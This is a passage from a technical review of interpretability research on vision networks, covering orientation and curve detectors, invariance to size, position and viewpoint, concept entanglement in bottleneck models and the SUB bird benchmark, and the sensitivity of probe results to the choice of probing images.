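where r(θ) is its response after subtracting its lowest response. The formula treats each response as an arrow at angle 2θ, because stripes look the same after half a turn, and measures how far the arrows point in the same direction. If a unit gives 4, 2, 0 and 2 at 0°, 45°, 90° and 135°, the two arrows of length 2 cancel, and S is 4/8, or 0.5.

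A unit that gives 104, 102, 100 and 102 also has an S of 0.5, because the subtraction removes the 100 that all four responses share. Mohan and colleagues count a unit as selective if its S is higher than shuffled orientation labels would normally produce. A unit with a smooth response curve can pass that test however shallow the curve is, so the number of selective units doesn't measure how much orientation affects their responses.

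Orientation-selective units were most common in early layers, and their responses typically fell to half of the peak within 15° to 40° of the preferred orientation. How far into the network this tuning lasted depended mainly on the training task. In the DINO models, which learn without labels, patterns with similar orientations stayed close together in activation space until about 60% of the way through the network. In AIMv2, which learns to predict successive parts of its input, this structure had collapsed by 10% of the way through. In MAE, it was still growing in the last layer. MAE learns to fill in hidden parts of images, a task for which the direction of edges is clearly useful.

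A linear readout could recover orientation at all depths, so the late layers keep this information even though fewer of their units are tuned to it. Testing units one at a time could therefore make a layer seem more invariant than it is.

### From curves to whole objects

Drawings can separate properties that nearly always occur together in photographs, though photographs are sometimes enough. For example, *High-Low Frequency Detectors* describes neurons that respond where fine detail meets a smooth area. This often happens at the edges of objects, but the neurons also respond where there is no object boundary, so they aren't boundary detectors.

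A plain drawing lacks most of what a later detector may need to respond strongly. Pospisil and colleagues compared the best photograph with the best drawing for the ten units in each layer that were most like V4 cells. The photograph produced about twice the drawing's response in the second to fourth layers, four to five times in the first two fully connected layers, and more than eight times in the output layer. The output unit for "red wolf" responds more strongly to drawings with upward points, which fits a wolf's ears, but pointed shapes alone activate it only weakly.

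A detector's sensitivity to shape is hard to measure with drawings when its response also depends on other features, such as colour. If a wolf detector responds strongly only when pointed ears and reddish fur appear together, changing the ears on a white silhouette would have little effect, while the same change in a photograph of a wolf could have a large one. A curve detector is easier to test with drawings because a bare curve contains nearly everything it responds to.

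The change from curves to objects begins one layer after 3b:379. Neuron 4a:406 looks like a detector for upward-facing curves, with unexplained responses at two other angles. In photographs, it responds to the tops of cups and pans seen at an angle, so Cammarata and colleagues think it is better described as a detector for tilted circles in three dimensions. They acknowledge that the choice of description is partly subjective. It still affects which changes a researcher should test, because viewing angle matters for a cup in a way it doesn't for a flat curve.

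A result for one object detector may not hold in a larger version of the same network. For the 2026 essay on interpretable neurons, Cammarata trained improved versions of InceptionV1 across a 300-fold range of sizes. In smaller networks, one neuron might respond to many kinds of car, while larger networks had separate neurons for specific kinds. A "car" neuron that tolerates changes in body shape in a small network may have no equally tolerant counterpart in a large one.

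## Does a detector respond alike at other sizes, positions and viewpoints?

A car driving past a camera changes size in the picture, moves across it and shows a different side, but it is still a car, so a "car" detector should keep responding. The design of a convolutional network helps with changes in position, because the network applies the same filters everywhere in the image. It helps less with changes in size and viewpoint, because a filter that matches a wheel 10 pixels wide doesn't match the same wheel at 40 pixels, and the front of a car has different parts from the side.

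### Size

In *Verification of Size Invariance in DNN Activations using Concept Embeddings*, Schwalbe (2021) tested whether detectors for human body parts favour people at one distance from the camera. The intended use was automated driving, where a network that recognised legs only at close range would be dangerous. Schwalbe trained detectors for legs, arms, feet, hands and eyes on two ImageNet classifiers, AlexNet and VGG16, and on Mask R-CNN, which finds and outlines each object in a photograph. The images came from MS COCO, a collection of everyday photographs in which annotators marked keypoints (people's joints and facial features).

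The detectors follow Net2Vec in using one weight per channel and producing a mask. Net2Vec's training method gave an average IoU below 0.05 for parts of objects, a score that a detector can reach by marking every pixel. Schwalbe got usable detectors by changing the optimiser and batch size and by training directly on the overlap between the predicted and labelled masks.

MS COCO doesn't record how far away people are, so Schwalbe estimated each person's height in pixels from the distances between keypoints, assuming standard body proportions. A limb that points towards the camera looks shorter than it is, so when the estimates from different limbs differed, Schwalbe kept the largest. The method worked for about 46% of the people. "Far" people had an estimated height of 0.2 to 0.38 times the height of the image, "middle" people 0.38 to 0.71, and "close" people 0.71 to 1.33.

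In the first test, Schwalbe trained each detector on people of all sizes and measured its IoU for each size separately. The scores differed, but no more than Schwalbe expected given that the same error lowers IoU more for small objects. Suppose a detector's mask covers a square body part but extends one pixel beyond it on every side. The IoU is 1,600/1,764, or 0.91, if the part is 40 pixels wide, but 100/144, or 0.69, if it is 10 pixels wide.

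The problem is severe for the smallest parts. Schwalbe labelled a foot with a dot whose width was 2.5% of the person's height, or one to two pixels for a "far" person in a 224-pixel image. A cell in AlexNet's last convolutional map is about 17 pixels across. No detector could outline such a foot accurately at that resolution, so a low score for distant feet is weak evidence about the network. The coarse resolution could also hide a modest real weakness for distant people.

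Schwalbe's second test largely avoids this difficulty by comparing two detectors on people of the same size, one trained on all sizes and the other only on that size. If the network represented near and distant legs along different directions, the specialised detector should do better. Sometimes it did worse, which suggests that the network uses at least some of the same features at every size.

Concept vectors trained on one object size point in roughly the same direction as the vector trained on all sizes. In the layers where detection worked best, their cosine similarity to the all-sizes vector was above 0.7, with the "far" vectors differing most. Some of this similarity is expected, since the all-sizes training set includes the images of each size. A cosine of 0.7 is an angle of about 45°, so vectors this similar are still far from identical. The best weighted sum of the size-specific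 vectors never had a similarity above 0.95 with the all-sizes vector, so training on one size at a time seems to lose some information.

Schwalbe also tested whether the detectors needed input from more than one cell at a time. A detector limited to one cell might rely on texture, while a larger window might let it use the shape of a whole arm or leg. Windows matched to the size of each body part improved some scores but rarely changed which layer worked best.

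Schwalbe concludes that the networks' representations of body parts are "mostly size invariant". The results support this in the sense that one set of channel weights can find body parts over a more than sixfold range of sizes. The evidence is weaker for hands and feet in AlexNet and VGG16, where the detectors worked poorly at any size.

Schwalbe never changed the size of the same person, so the results don't isolate the detector's sensitivity to size. Near and distant people in photographs probably also differ in pose and in how much of the body is visible. The masks are also yes-or-no outputs, so they don't show changes in the strength of the response.

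A probe that sums over all the cells of a map adds its own sensitivity to object size. Lysnæs-Larsen and colleagues found that the photographs closest to their ordinary "car" vector and to their mask-trained one showed cars of noticeably different sizes. They attribute this to the summing. They did not test probes that take each channel's largest value instead.

### Position

When an object moves, its pattern in a convolutional feature map moves with it. Let f(x) be the feature maps for image x, and let g be a change such as a shift to the right. The layer is equivariant to g if

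f(g(x)) = g(f(x)),

which means that shifting the image shifts the maps in the same way. It would be invariant if f(g(x)) = f(x), with no change in the maps at all. Convolution gives approximate equivariance to shifts. The late layer of ResNet-50 that Lysnæs-Larsen and colleagues probed has one cell for every 32 pixels, so moving a car 32 pixels to the right moves its pattern by about one cell. Smaller shifts can change the values within cells, and objects near the edge of the picture behave differently.

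This movement can change the score of a probe that has a separate weight for each position. For example, a channel that responds to stripes might have only two cells, left and right. Stripes on the left give activations of (4, 0), and stripes on the right give (0, 4). A probe with weights (1, 1) scores 4 in both cases, but a probe with weights (1, 0) scores 4 for stripes on the left and 0 for stripes on the right. If all the striped training images have their stripes on the left, the right-hand cell is always 0, so training that starts from zero weights leaves that cell's weight at zero. The resulting probe is labeled "striped" but detects only stripes on the left.

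Nicolson and colleagues make such preferences visible by calculating the length of the concept vector at each position:

S(h, w) = √( Σ_c v(c, h, w)² )

They use the length rather than the average because large positive and negative weights could cancel in an average, even though both affect the result. When they trained "red" vectors on drawings with red objects only on the left, S was large on the left and close to zero on the right. They got similar results with ImageNet photographs after greying out either the middle or the edges.

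When red objects could appear anywhere in the image, S was even across the map, but only after averaging over many vectors. Each "striped" vector for ResNet-50 had an uneven pattern that changed with the random images used as negatives. A researcher who trains only one probe may get a detector that responds more strongly at some positions by chance. Averaging many vectors reduces this unevenness, and using a probe with one weight per channel removes it.

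A preference for certain positions is sometimes correct. Nicolson and colleagues also studied a skin lesion classifier, and one of their concepts was "dark corners", the black corners that a circular lens opening leaves in some photographs. In earlier layers, the vector for this concept was longest in the corners, as it should be. But the vector for "dark borders" was longest at the top, which suggested that the probing images needed more examples with dark borders elsewhere.

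### Testing whether a class depends on location

Position-specific vectors can also show whether a network's class score depends on where a concept appears. Nicolson and colleagues trained a network on drawings with classes such as "striped triangles on the left", then made separate concept vectors for stripes on the left and stripes on the right. For each vector, they calculated the share of images in the class that had a positive class sensitivity. They compared this with the share for vectors trained on random images, which is usually about half.

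The shares were high for "striped left" and "triangle left". For "striped right" and "triangle right", they often did not differ significantly from those for random vectors. The network therefore used stripes and triangles differently depending on their location. This was expected because the class definition required it, so the experiment mainly shows that the method can detect a dependence on location. The ordinary "striped" and "triangle" vectors also had high shares, so a researcher who tested only those would not have seen that location mattered.

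For ResNet-50 on ImageNet, nobody knows the right answer in advance. Nicolson and colleagues compared the middle of the picture with its edges. For some classes, including "anemone fish" and "spiny lobster", they found a concept that raised the score more often than random vectors did in one location and less often in the other. They also found preliminary evidence that position-specific vectors exist in transformers, although the map of S doesn't work for those networks.

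### The corner of the building photographs

A detector's preference for a position can also come from the network itself. Lysnæs-Larsen and colleagues were surprised that the "building" probes preferred an upper corner of the photograph, because a probe that detects sky should respond to the whole sky rather than to one spot.

They suspect that padding is the cause. A convolutional network usually adds a border of zeros around each feature map so that filters can cover the edges. A filter that responds to a change from dark to light may then respond along the border of any bright picture, and later layers can combine these responses into a signal of how close something is to the edge. This could lead a channel to respond to sky mainly when it is in a corner.

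Probes with one weight per channel help separate the two explanations, because such a probe can't respond more strongly to a corner unless some of the network's channels already do. These probes responded to the corner much less, but still showed some of the effect. Much of the effect therefore seems to come from the probe's separate weights, and some from the network. Lysnæs-Larsen and colleagues did not change the padding to see whether the remaining effect went away, so the role of padding is still a conjecture.

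### Viewpoint

Turning an object reveals parts that were hidden, which shifting or enlarging the picture cannot do. Neurons in one region of the macaque brain are partly invariant to this change, responding alike to the left and right profiles of a face but differently to its front. In *Emergence of brain-like mirror-symmetric viewpoint tuning in convolutional neural networks*, Farzmahdi, Zarco and colleagues (2024) looked for the same pattern in image classifiers.

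They rendered 225 objects from nine categories, such as faces, cars, chairs and flowers, at nine angles between left profile and right profile. Every picture was greyscale, with the same average brightness and contrast, so these properties couldn't explain any similarity between views. For each object and layer, they calculated a distance D(j, k) between the activations for views j and k, equal to 1 minus their correlation. They then calculated an index, the correlation between D(j, k) and D(j, k′) across pairs of views, where k′ is the mirror image of view k. The index is 1 if a layer responds differently to different views but identically to mirrored ones, because the two distances then always match.

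For faces, chairs, aeroplanes, tools and animals, the index was below 0.1 in AlexNet's convolutional layers and rose above 0.6 in the first fully connected layer. Cars and boats had high values from the first layer on because their front and back halves are similar, so a side view looks nearly the same as its mirror image. The index stayed low for fruits and flowers, which look much the same from every side. A low index can therefore mean either that a layer distinguishes mirrored views or that it hardly distinguishes any views.

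The jump in the index did not depend on the particular weights of the fully connected layer. When Farzmahdi and colleagues replaced that layer with a simple average over each feature map, the index was about as high. The last convolutional layer must therefore already be roughly equivariant to reflection. If g flips an image or a map, and h averages each map, then

h(f(g(x))) = h(g(f(x))) = h(f(x)).

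The first step uses equivariance, and the second holds because flipping a map doesn't change its average.

Convolution alone does not make a network equivariant to flips or quarter turns. A filter for noses that point left may not respond once the picture is flipped, so a network needs channels that respond to noses pointing either way. In the trained AlexNet, equivariance to left-right flips increased through the convolutional layers. It was weaker for upside-down flips and weaker still for quarter turns. In an untrained AlexNet, equivariance started higher but fell in the deeper layers.

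To find out what part of training matters, Farzmahdi and colleagues trained four networks of the same design and tested them on the rendered objects:

| Training images | Labels for mirrored images | Index for faces in the fully connected layers |
|---|---|---|
| Small photographs of animals and vehicles | No mirrored copies added | High |
| House-number digits | No mirrored copies added | Very low |
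| Digits, half of them mirrored | Same class as the original digit | High |
| Digits, half of them mirrored | Ten new classes | Low |

The last two networks were trained on the same images with different labels, so the difference in their responses must come from the task. A network trained to label a 7 and a mirrored 7 as the same digit develops features that also respond alike to the two profiles of a face, although no training image was supposed to show a face. Most animals and vehicles have matching left and right sides, so a network trained on ordinary photographs similarly has to give mirrored views the same label.

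Small features account for most of the mirror symmetry in units' responses. Farzmahdi and colleagues selected units with mirror-symmetric responses and kept only the quarter of each object's pixels that most affected those units. The responses stayed mirror-symmetric, even when the researchers moved the remaining patches to random places. The symmetry was lost when they removed those pixels and kept the rest. A unit could therefore respond alike to the two sides of a car because both show wheels and windows, without representing the car as a solid object.

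The same pattern appeared in every convolutional network that Farzmahdi and colleagues tested, including VGG16 and ResNet-50, but not in a vision transformer. Responding alike to mirrored views is a disadvantage in some tasks. *Large Vision Models Can Solve Mental Rotation Problems* (2025) tests whether several transformers' internal representations can distinguish a rotated object from its rotated mirror image. A detector that ignored every change of viewpoint and reflection could not help with that task, which requires information about the object's pose.

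### Correct predictions without invariant neurons

A network may recognise an object after a change, such as blur, either because its detectors ignore the change or because they have learned what certain changed objects look like. The networks that Jang and colleagues trained with transformed images of only some categories can help distinguish these explanations. Neurons that ignore blur in general should still work for a category whose training images were never blurred, whereas neurons that have learned only what certain blurred objects look like would be of little use there.

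When only a few categories had transformed images in training, the networks classified transformed images from those categories accurately, but not those from the rest. As more categories included transformed training images, accuracy on the remaining categories improved, and neurons in the second-to-last layer became more invariant to the transformation. With enough such categories, the neurons were almost equally invariant for categories with and without transformed training images. The invariance of a network's neurons predicted its accuracy on categories without transformed training images, but not on categories with them.

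How well invariance carried over to categories that were not transformed in training depended heavily on the type of transformation. In AlexNet networks trained to recognise faces, a few examples with altered colours were enough for invariance to carry over to other people's faces, perhaps because ordinary photographs already vary in lighting. For blurring, more categories had to be transformed. Invariance to rotation by 90° or 180° carried over very little. Invariance increased about twice as much for local changes such as blurring as for geometric changes such as rotation and thinning. On ImageNet, whose categories are much more varied, invariance to blur and noise spread more slowly than among faces.

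Networks that can recognise rotated objects without rotation-invariant neurons seem to rely partly on neurons specialised for particular orientations. Jang and colleagues found neurons that respond mainly to rotated images, others that respond mainly to upright images, and many in between. For example, one neuron might give 8 for an upright car and 0 for an upside-down one, while another does the reverse. Their sum is 8 for both pictures, so a class score based on it doesn't change, even though each neuron responds to only one orientation. The sum is a car detector that ignores this rotation, and a probe might find it where a search of single neurons would not.

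These results show that correct predictions after a change are weak evidence that any particular detector is invariant to that change. The rotations were of a flat picture, so the results don't show how neurons respond to an unseen side of a car.

### Architecture, training and the probe

Tolerance of left-right flips depends on an architecture that applies each filter at every position, training that produces features that respond to both an object and its mirror image, and pooling that discards which side of the map those features are on. Pooling alone would not be enough if the filters responded only to noses pointing left.

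A detector responds alike at different positions mainly because of the network's convolutional architecture, but its responses can still vary with position if the probe has separate weights for each position or if the network picks up signals from the image border. Similar responses across viewpoints and rotations depend much more on the training images and labels. Nothing in a standard convolutional network makes a side view and a front view produce the same features, and the probe can only combine features that the network already has.

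Two comparisons can help identify the source of an invariance. Running the same test on an untrained copy of the network, as Farzmahdi and colleagues did for mirrored views, shows how much of the invariance is due to training. Testing two kinds of probe on the same activations shows how much is due to the probe. Schwalbe's study did not test an untrained network, so the source of its result is less certain. Even random filters respond to colour, and skin has much the same colour at any distance, so some of the similarity between detectors for near and distant hands might exist before training.

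## Can a detector tell an attribute from the object that usually has it?

If every blue jay in the training photographs has a blue crown, "blue crown" and "blue jay" fit the data equally well. A detector that has learned either one responds the same way to any ordinary blue jay, so finding out which it has learned requires a bird that fits only one of the two, such as a blue jay without a blue crown.

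Nicolson and colleagues give a formal definition of entanglement, where one vector encodes two concepts. A vector **v**₁ for concept 1 is entangled with concept 2 if

**v**₁ · **z**⁺ > **v**₁ · **z**⁻

for all activations **z**⁺ from images with concept 2 and all activations **z**⁻ from images without it. A "triangle" vector is therefore entangled with "red" if every picture containing red gets a higher triangle score than every picture without red. The condition is strict, since one red picture with a low score is enough to break it. In their experiments, Nicolson and colleagues use a looser measure, the cosine similarity between the two concept vectors.

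### Red triangles

Nicolson and colleagues used Elements, their generator of simple drawings, to test for entanglement. They made three versions of the dataset that differ in how often red and triangles occur together, trained a network on each, and compared the vectors for "red" and "triangle".

| Rule for the drawings | Similarity of the "red" and "triangle" vectors |
|---|---|
| Every combination of colour, shape and texture is equally likely | No positive association |
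| Only triangles can be red, but triangles can have other colours | Slightly positive |
| Red and triangles always occur together | Almost as high as between two vectors for the same concept |

If the images used to train the "red" probe also show only red triangles, some of this association could come from those images rather than from the network. Training a probe on red squares would help to distinguish between these two sources.

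Vectors for concepts that exclude each other, such as "red" and "blue", often pointed in partly opposite directions. The "red" vector therefore also encodes "not blue" and "not green". Adding a blue square to a drawing of a red shape might lower the drawing's score for "red", even though the red shape is still there.

Entanglement can also produce a misleading explanation of a class. Colour is irrelevant to the class "striped triangles". In the first version of the dataset, only the "stripes" and "triangle" vectors consistently raised the class score, but in the second version, the "red" vector raised it too. The network correctly classified all 2,374 test images that contained striped triangles, so Nicolson and colleagues think the network is unlikely to use red, and attribute the "red" vector's effect to the overlap between the vectors.

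Perfect accuracy shows that the network doesn't need red, but it could still use red as extra evidence for a triangle, because every red shape in that dataset is one. Comparing a red striped square with a blue striped square would be a better test, because a network that doesn't use colour should not give the red square a higher triangle score.

### Which of two correlated concepts a network learns

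When two concepts always appear together, a network may learn one and use it to predict both. Heidemann, Monnet and Roscher (2023), in *Concept Correlation and Its Effects on Concept-Based Models*, tested this with computer-generated pictures, each showing two to four three-dimensional shapes. They trained a network to report which of six kinds of shape were present. They varied how often a torus (a ring) and an icosphere (a ball made of flat triangles) appeared together, then tested the network on pictures in which the two appeared independently of each other.

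The network recognised the torus equally well at every level of correlation. Its accuracy for the icosphere fell once the correlation reached about 0.9, or at a lower correlation with less training data. When the two always appeared together, accuracy was 99.5% for the torus and 43.1% for the icosphere. A detector that responded to the torus instead of the icosphere would be right about half the time, so the network had probably learned the torus and ignored the icosphere.

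Other pairs gave a different result. When spheres and cylinders always appeared together, accuracy was about 71% for both. If each shape is in half of the test pictures, a detector that responds to either one would score 75%, because it goes wrong only when the other shape appears alone. The measured accuracy is close to that, which suggests a mixed detector for both shapes rather than a good detector for one.

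Accuracy also fell for other concepts. When cubes always appeared with tori, accuracy for cylinders fell to 77%, although cylinders were not correlated with either shape. Perhaps the network never had to learn what a cube looks like, and so never learned how a cube differs from a cylinder.

In CUB, the collection of 11,788 bird photographs that most bottleneck models use, many pairs of concepts nearly always appear together, such as a blue forehead and a blue crown. Heidemann and colleagues compared images that had both or neither of the concepts in a pair with images that had only one. The more strongly the two concepts were correlated, the worse the model did on images with only one of them. When they edited a bird's bill out of a photograph, the model still predicted the bill's colour, length and shape with high confidence. For two of these concepts, it did so even when the whole head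 was missing.

These two tests don't always give the same result. On German traffic signs, the digits 1 and 2 often occur together. Accuracy for "1" was similar whether or not the 2 was also present, which suggests a good detector. But removing the 1 from a sign barely changed the output for "1", while removing the 2 changed it. Heidemann and colleagues suggest that the detectors also use other features of the signs, which a comparison of two concepts at a time would miss.

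### Replacing one attribute of a bird

Editing a bird's bill out of a photograph shows whether a detector needs the bill, but not whether it would recognise a different one. The SUB benchmark, from Bader and colleagues, replaces an attribute instead of removing it. Such pictures are difficult to make because image generators, like the detectors, tend to associate an object with its usual attributes. When Bader and colleagues prompted the generator FLUX for a blue jay with a yellow crown, it produced an ordinary blue jay.

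Bader and colleagues solved this by generating two pictures at once from the same random noise. One prompt asks for a blue jay with a yellow crown, and the other for any bird with a yellow crown, which the generator can draw easily. For shapes and patterns, the second prompt instead names a species that has the attribute, such as a brown thrasher for a spotted breast. At each step, the generator predicts the noise to remove from each picture. The method replaces the two predictions with their average where they are close and keeps them separate elsewhere. Averaging covers the whole picture at first and then gradually stops, so the pictures share a layout but can end up as different birds. The second picture is then discarded.

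They then filtered the species, attributes and images in several steps:

1. They generated 20 pictures of each of the 200 CUB species and kept the 33 species for which a bird classifier recognised all 20.
2. They kept 45 attributes that a vision-language model, which answers questions about images, could identify in real CUB photographs with at least 90% accuracy. This gave 33 × 45 = 1,485 pairings of species and attribute.
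3. They generated 500 images for each pairing and kept the 50 in which the same model was most confident of seeing the new attribute. If fewer than 50 images passed, they dropped the pairing, which left 831.
4. People checked 40 images for each attribute. Bader and colleagues dropped attributes that were clearly visible in fewer than 90% of them, as well as individual pairings with unwanted changes or birds that already had the attribute.

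This left 768 pairings with 50 images each, or 38,400 images, covering 32 attributes. (The abstract's figure of 45 is the number of candidate attributes.) In the human checks, 98.9% of the attribute labels were correct.

The filtering favours pictures in which the new attribute is easy to see, so a faint edit can't explain a detector's failure to find it. But the rest of the bird doesn't always stay the same. People recognised the original species more than half the time for 27 of the 33 species, and more than 90% of the time for only 10. SUB is therefore better for testing whether a detector finds a visible attribute on an unusual bird than for measuring the effect of changing that attribute alone.

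### What the bottleneck models detected

Bader and colleagues report how often a model detects the new attribute, such as the yellow crown, and how often it correctly rejects the old one, such as the blue crown. Neither score means much alone, because a model that always outputs "absent" scores 0% on the first and 100% on the second. The last column of the table is the sum of the two scores minus 100. It is 100 for a perfect model and 0 for one that outputs random labels or always gives the same output. A model that recognises the species and outputs its usual attributes gets −100, because it misses every new attribute and reports every old one.

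| Model | Training labels | Accuracy on ordinary CUB concepts | New attribute detected | Old attribute rejected | Sum − 100 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Independent | Species, yes/no | 96.7% | 40.8% | 51.6% | −7.6 |
| Joint | Species, yes/no | 96.9% | 34.3% | 54.0% | −11.7 |
| One network per concept | Species, yes/no | 79.4% | 0.4% | 100.0% | 0.4 |
| Concept embedding model | Species, yes/no | 81.3% | 45.7% | 87.2% | 32.9 |
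| Independent | Species, soft | 85.5% | 12.9% | 94.0% | 6.9 |
| Joint | Species, soft | 86.1% | 5.8% | 94.0% | −0.2 |
| Independent | Image, yes/no | 85.3% | 32.8% | 73.6% | 6.4 |
| Joint | Image, yes/no | 86.0% | 27.1% | 67.1% | −5.8 |
| Independent | Image, soft | 82.6% | 11.2% | 91.6% | 2.8 |
| Joint | Image, soft | 75.8% | 6.1% | 92.4% | −1.5 |
| People | – | 82.5% | 94.0% | 96.8% | 90.8 |

"Species" labels give every photograph of a species the same attributes, while "image" labels describe the individual photograph. Soft labels record how confident the annotators were. Bader and colleagues say in their text that the model with scores of 11.2% and 91.6% was trained on soft species labels, but their table lists soft image labels. Either way, models trained on soft labels rarely detect the new attribute.

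The independently trained model gets 96.7% of concepts right on ordinary birds but detects the new attribute only 40.8% of the time. It reports the old attribute, which is no longer there, 48.4% of the time. Bader and colleagues stress that every model detects the new attribute less often than a coin toss would. That comparison is a little harsh, because most birds lack most attributes and training therefore favors the answer "absent". But that bias can't explain why a model reports the old attribute more often than the new one.

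Bader and colleagues conclude that the models memorise each species' list of attributes, as in the example of the blue jay with a yellow crown. Pure memorisation of the original species' list would give an average score of −100, but the models' averages don't match that. The independent model drops the old attribute about half the time, so something in the changed picture must affect its output. It may detect part of the change, or it may respond as if the altered bird were another species and output that species' list. Comparing each output with the lists for all 200 species would help show how often the second explanation is right.

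The concept embedding model, which represents each concept with a vector instead of a single number, does much better than the others. It detects the new attribute 45.7% of the time and wrongly reports the old one only 12.8% of the time. It still does far worse than humans, and its advantage disappeared in a later test with different training.

Some of the failure might come from using generated images, since the models were trained on photographs. The bird classifier's perfect scores on generated pictures of the 33 species suggest that the artificial style isn't a serious obstacle, although Bader and colleagues chose those species because of those scores. A stricter control would test the bottleneck models on generated birds with no attribute replaced.

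### The part played by the labels

Training on labels that depend only on the species rewards a network for recognising the species, and can penalise it for correctly predicting which attributes are visible. For the 17 attributes that are both in SUB and among the 112 concepts usually used for training, Bader and colleagues looked at photographs of species that are supposed to have the attribute. The annotations of the individual photographs agreed with the species label only 57.5% of the time. The disagreements may come from annotator mistakes, birds facing away, or females with different colours. If the network predicts "absent" for one of these photographs, the prediction counts as an error in training, even when the attribute isn't visible.

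The mismatch also explains how the models can score higher than people on ordinary birds. The human score of 82.5% is the share of image annotations that match the species labels. A network trained on species labels can score 96.7% by the same standard because it only has to learn which attributes belong to each species.

Labeling photographs individually helped only slightly, although it should remove this incentive. With yes-or-no labels, the independent model's combined score rose from −7.6 to 6.4, but the model detected the new attribute less often. Species and attributes remain strongly correlated in the photographs, however annotators label them. The image labels are also noisy, and when an annotator's answer is hard to predict from the picture, the usual answer for that species is a good guess.

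### Vision-language models and newer bottleneck models

Many newer interpretable classifiers use vision-language models such as CLIP, which learn from very large collections of captioned images. Bader and colleagues tested six such models. For each attribute, such as crown colour, the model had to pick one of the possible options or "none". Random guessing would pick the new attribute 9.3% of the time.

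The six models chose the new attribute between 39.2% and 46.8% of the time, compared with 92.4% for people. These results are better than the concept embedding model's similar score of 45.7%, because the six models had many more possible answers to choose from. They chose the old attribute between 18% and 27% of the time, two to three times as often as random guessing would. The models therefore detect many of the replaced attributes, but their learned associations with the species still affect their answers.

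Alshami, Agnihotri and colleagues (2026), in *CBM-Bench*, repeated the SUB test with a standard bottleneck model and five later variants. The standard model detected the new attribute 28% of the time and rejected the old one 61% of the time. For the variants, these rates were 31% to 34% and 50% to 59%. All six models reported the old attribute more often than the new one. Five of the six had a concept accuracy of 95% or 96% on ordinary birds.

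One of the variants was a concept embedding model, which this time detected 33% and rejected 52%. Its combined score was −15, compared with 33 in the original study. Its accuracy on ordinary birds was 96%, up from 81% in the original, so the two studies must have trained or labelled their models differently. The earlier result therefore can't be due to the model's design alone. The original model may even have done better on unusual birds because it had learned the species lists less well.

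Three of the variants pass only yes-or-no answers to the class predictor, which stops the concept outputs from carrying extra information about the class. Alshami and colleagues found that these models had almost no leakage of this kind and had higher "purity", which measures how much better each labelled concept matches its best output than its second-best output. But on SUB, the models' combined scores were between −18 and −14, no better than the rest.

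High purity doesn't guarantee a good score on SUB because purity compares the outputs with the labels of ordinary photographs. An output that detects species with a blue crown, rather than the blue crown itself, still matches the "blue crown" labels perfectly, so it counts as pure.

Maps of which pixels affect an output could show whether a crown detector responds to the crown, but the results depend on the mapping method. For the same models, between 26% and 40% of the evidence for a concept fell on the labelled part of the bird with a method called Grad-CAM, compared with between 53% and 68% with a variant called Guided Grad-CAM.

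### Information that the detector can't read

A detector may miss an attribute because the network has discarded the information, or because the network keeps it in a form the detector can't use. *Measuring What Matters* (Skirzyński, Cheon and colleagues, 2026) introduces a synthetic benchmark that makes it easier to tell these two causes apart. It contains drawings of fictional robots, and a known rule determines each robot's type from its body parts. One of these parts is the feet, which are either pointy or flat. Each shape has five subtypes, and the training images show only six of the ten.

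Someone listing concepts from the training images might include these six subtypes but miss the more general concept of pointy feet. In the test, 40% of robots have an unseen subtype, so every foot concept on the list is false for them. Even after the researchers corrected all the concept outputs, a standard bottleneck model classified only 77% of these robots correctly, compared with 92% of the others. When the list contained foot shape as a single concept, the figures were 91% and 93%.

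The concept embedding model can carry information beyond its listed concepts, but it did not make up for the missing one. A probe trained on its internal vectors for robots with unseen feet could tell pointy feet from flat ones 99% of the time, so the vectors did contain the shape of those feet. The network represented that shape differently from the shape of familiar feet, because a probe trained on robots with familiar feet got between 30% and 90% of the unseen ones right.

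The yellow-crowned blue jay is a slightly different problem because it combines a familiar colour with a familiar bird. But the activations might also encode its crown colour in a form that the "yellow crown" detector never learned to recognise. One way to find out would be to train a new probe on half of the SUB species and test it on the other half.

Skirzyński and colleagues also built a benchmark of Sudoku boards, which shows how small detection errors add up. A board is valid only if it satisfies 27 rules, each with its own detector. When the images were blurrier, each detector was only a few percentage points less accurate, but the share of boards with at least one wrong detection rose from a quarter to more than half. A bird model has 112 concepts, so at 96.7% accuracy it makes between three and four errors per photograph on average.

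### Proposed remedies

Heidemann and colleagues suggest training a separate network for each concept, so that a detector can't use features learned for another one. They also give more weight in training to images that contain only one of two correlated concepts, and report promising initial results. On SUB, separate networks almost never detected a new attribute, and their 79.4% accuracy on ordinary birds is probably close to what a model would get by always predicting "absent".

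Weighting works only if some training images show one concept without the other. Some birds have a blue crown without a blue forehead, so a network can learn to separate those two concepts. But if every blue jay has the label "blue crown", no training image separates the crown from the species, so weighting cannot help the network tell them apart.

Another approach adjusts the concept vectors without changing the network. *Post-Hoc Concept Disentanglement* (2025) adds a penalty that pushes the vectors for different concepts towards right angles while keeping each one aligned with its own concept. In tests on photographs of faces and computer-generated birds, adding or removing one concept with the adjusted vectors had less effect on correlated concepts.

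But vectors at right angles can still respond to the same change in an image. Suppose a layer has two activations, with (1, 0) as the "red" vector and (0, 1) as the "triangle" vector. If repainting a blue triangle red changes the activations by (1, 0.5), the triangle score rises by 0.5. To ignore colour, the triangle vector has to be at right angles to the change in activations that repainting causes, which may differ from the vector that best detects red. It is also unclear whether researchers should remove every association, since some are real. *Understanding Inter-Concept Relationships in Concept-Based Models* criticises these models for nearly the opposite problem, failing to capture the relationships between concepts.

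The most direct remedy is to train on more varied combinations, as *Does Data Scaling Lead to Visual Compositional Generalization?* (2025) recommends. The experiment with the torus and icosphere gives a rough idea of how many exceptions a network needs. If each shape appears in half of the pictures, a correlation of 0.9 means that 5% of pictures contain only one of the two. Accuracy for the icosphere began to fall at about that correlation, so a network trained on the full set could distinguish the shapes as long as somewhat more than 5% of the pictures contained only one of them. With less training data, it needed a larger share of such pictures.

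Bird photographs are more complicated than drawings of six shapes, and there are no real blue jays with yellow crowns to photograph. Generated images like those in SUB could supply such unusual combinations of species and attribute. Researchers would then have to test the network on combinations left out of training, because it could memorise the new ones it was trained on.

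## How much does the result depend on the probing images and the layer?

A probe's response to a repainted car depends on the network, the images used to train the probe, and the layer it reads. Anyone who reports the result as a fact about the network assumes that other images and another layer would give similar results. Researchers who checked this assumption found that it is often wrong.

### One network, two sets of probing images

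In *Overlooked Factors in Concept-based Explanations*, Ramaswamy, Kim and colleagues (2023) changed only the probing images and kept the same network, a ResNet-18 that sorts photographs into 365 kinds of scene. They used two image collections, ADE20k with 19,733 images and Pascal with 10,103, both part of Broden.

When 123 neurons were named with Network Dissection, once using ADE20k and once using Pascal, 60 of them got very different names. Neuron 239 was named "pool table" with ADE20k and "horse" with Pascal. The neuron's weights are the same in both cases, but the name affects how a researcher tests it next, since someone who thinks it detects horses will test it with brown and white horses.

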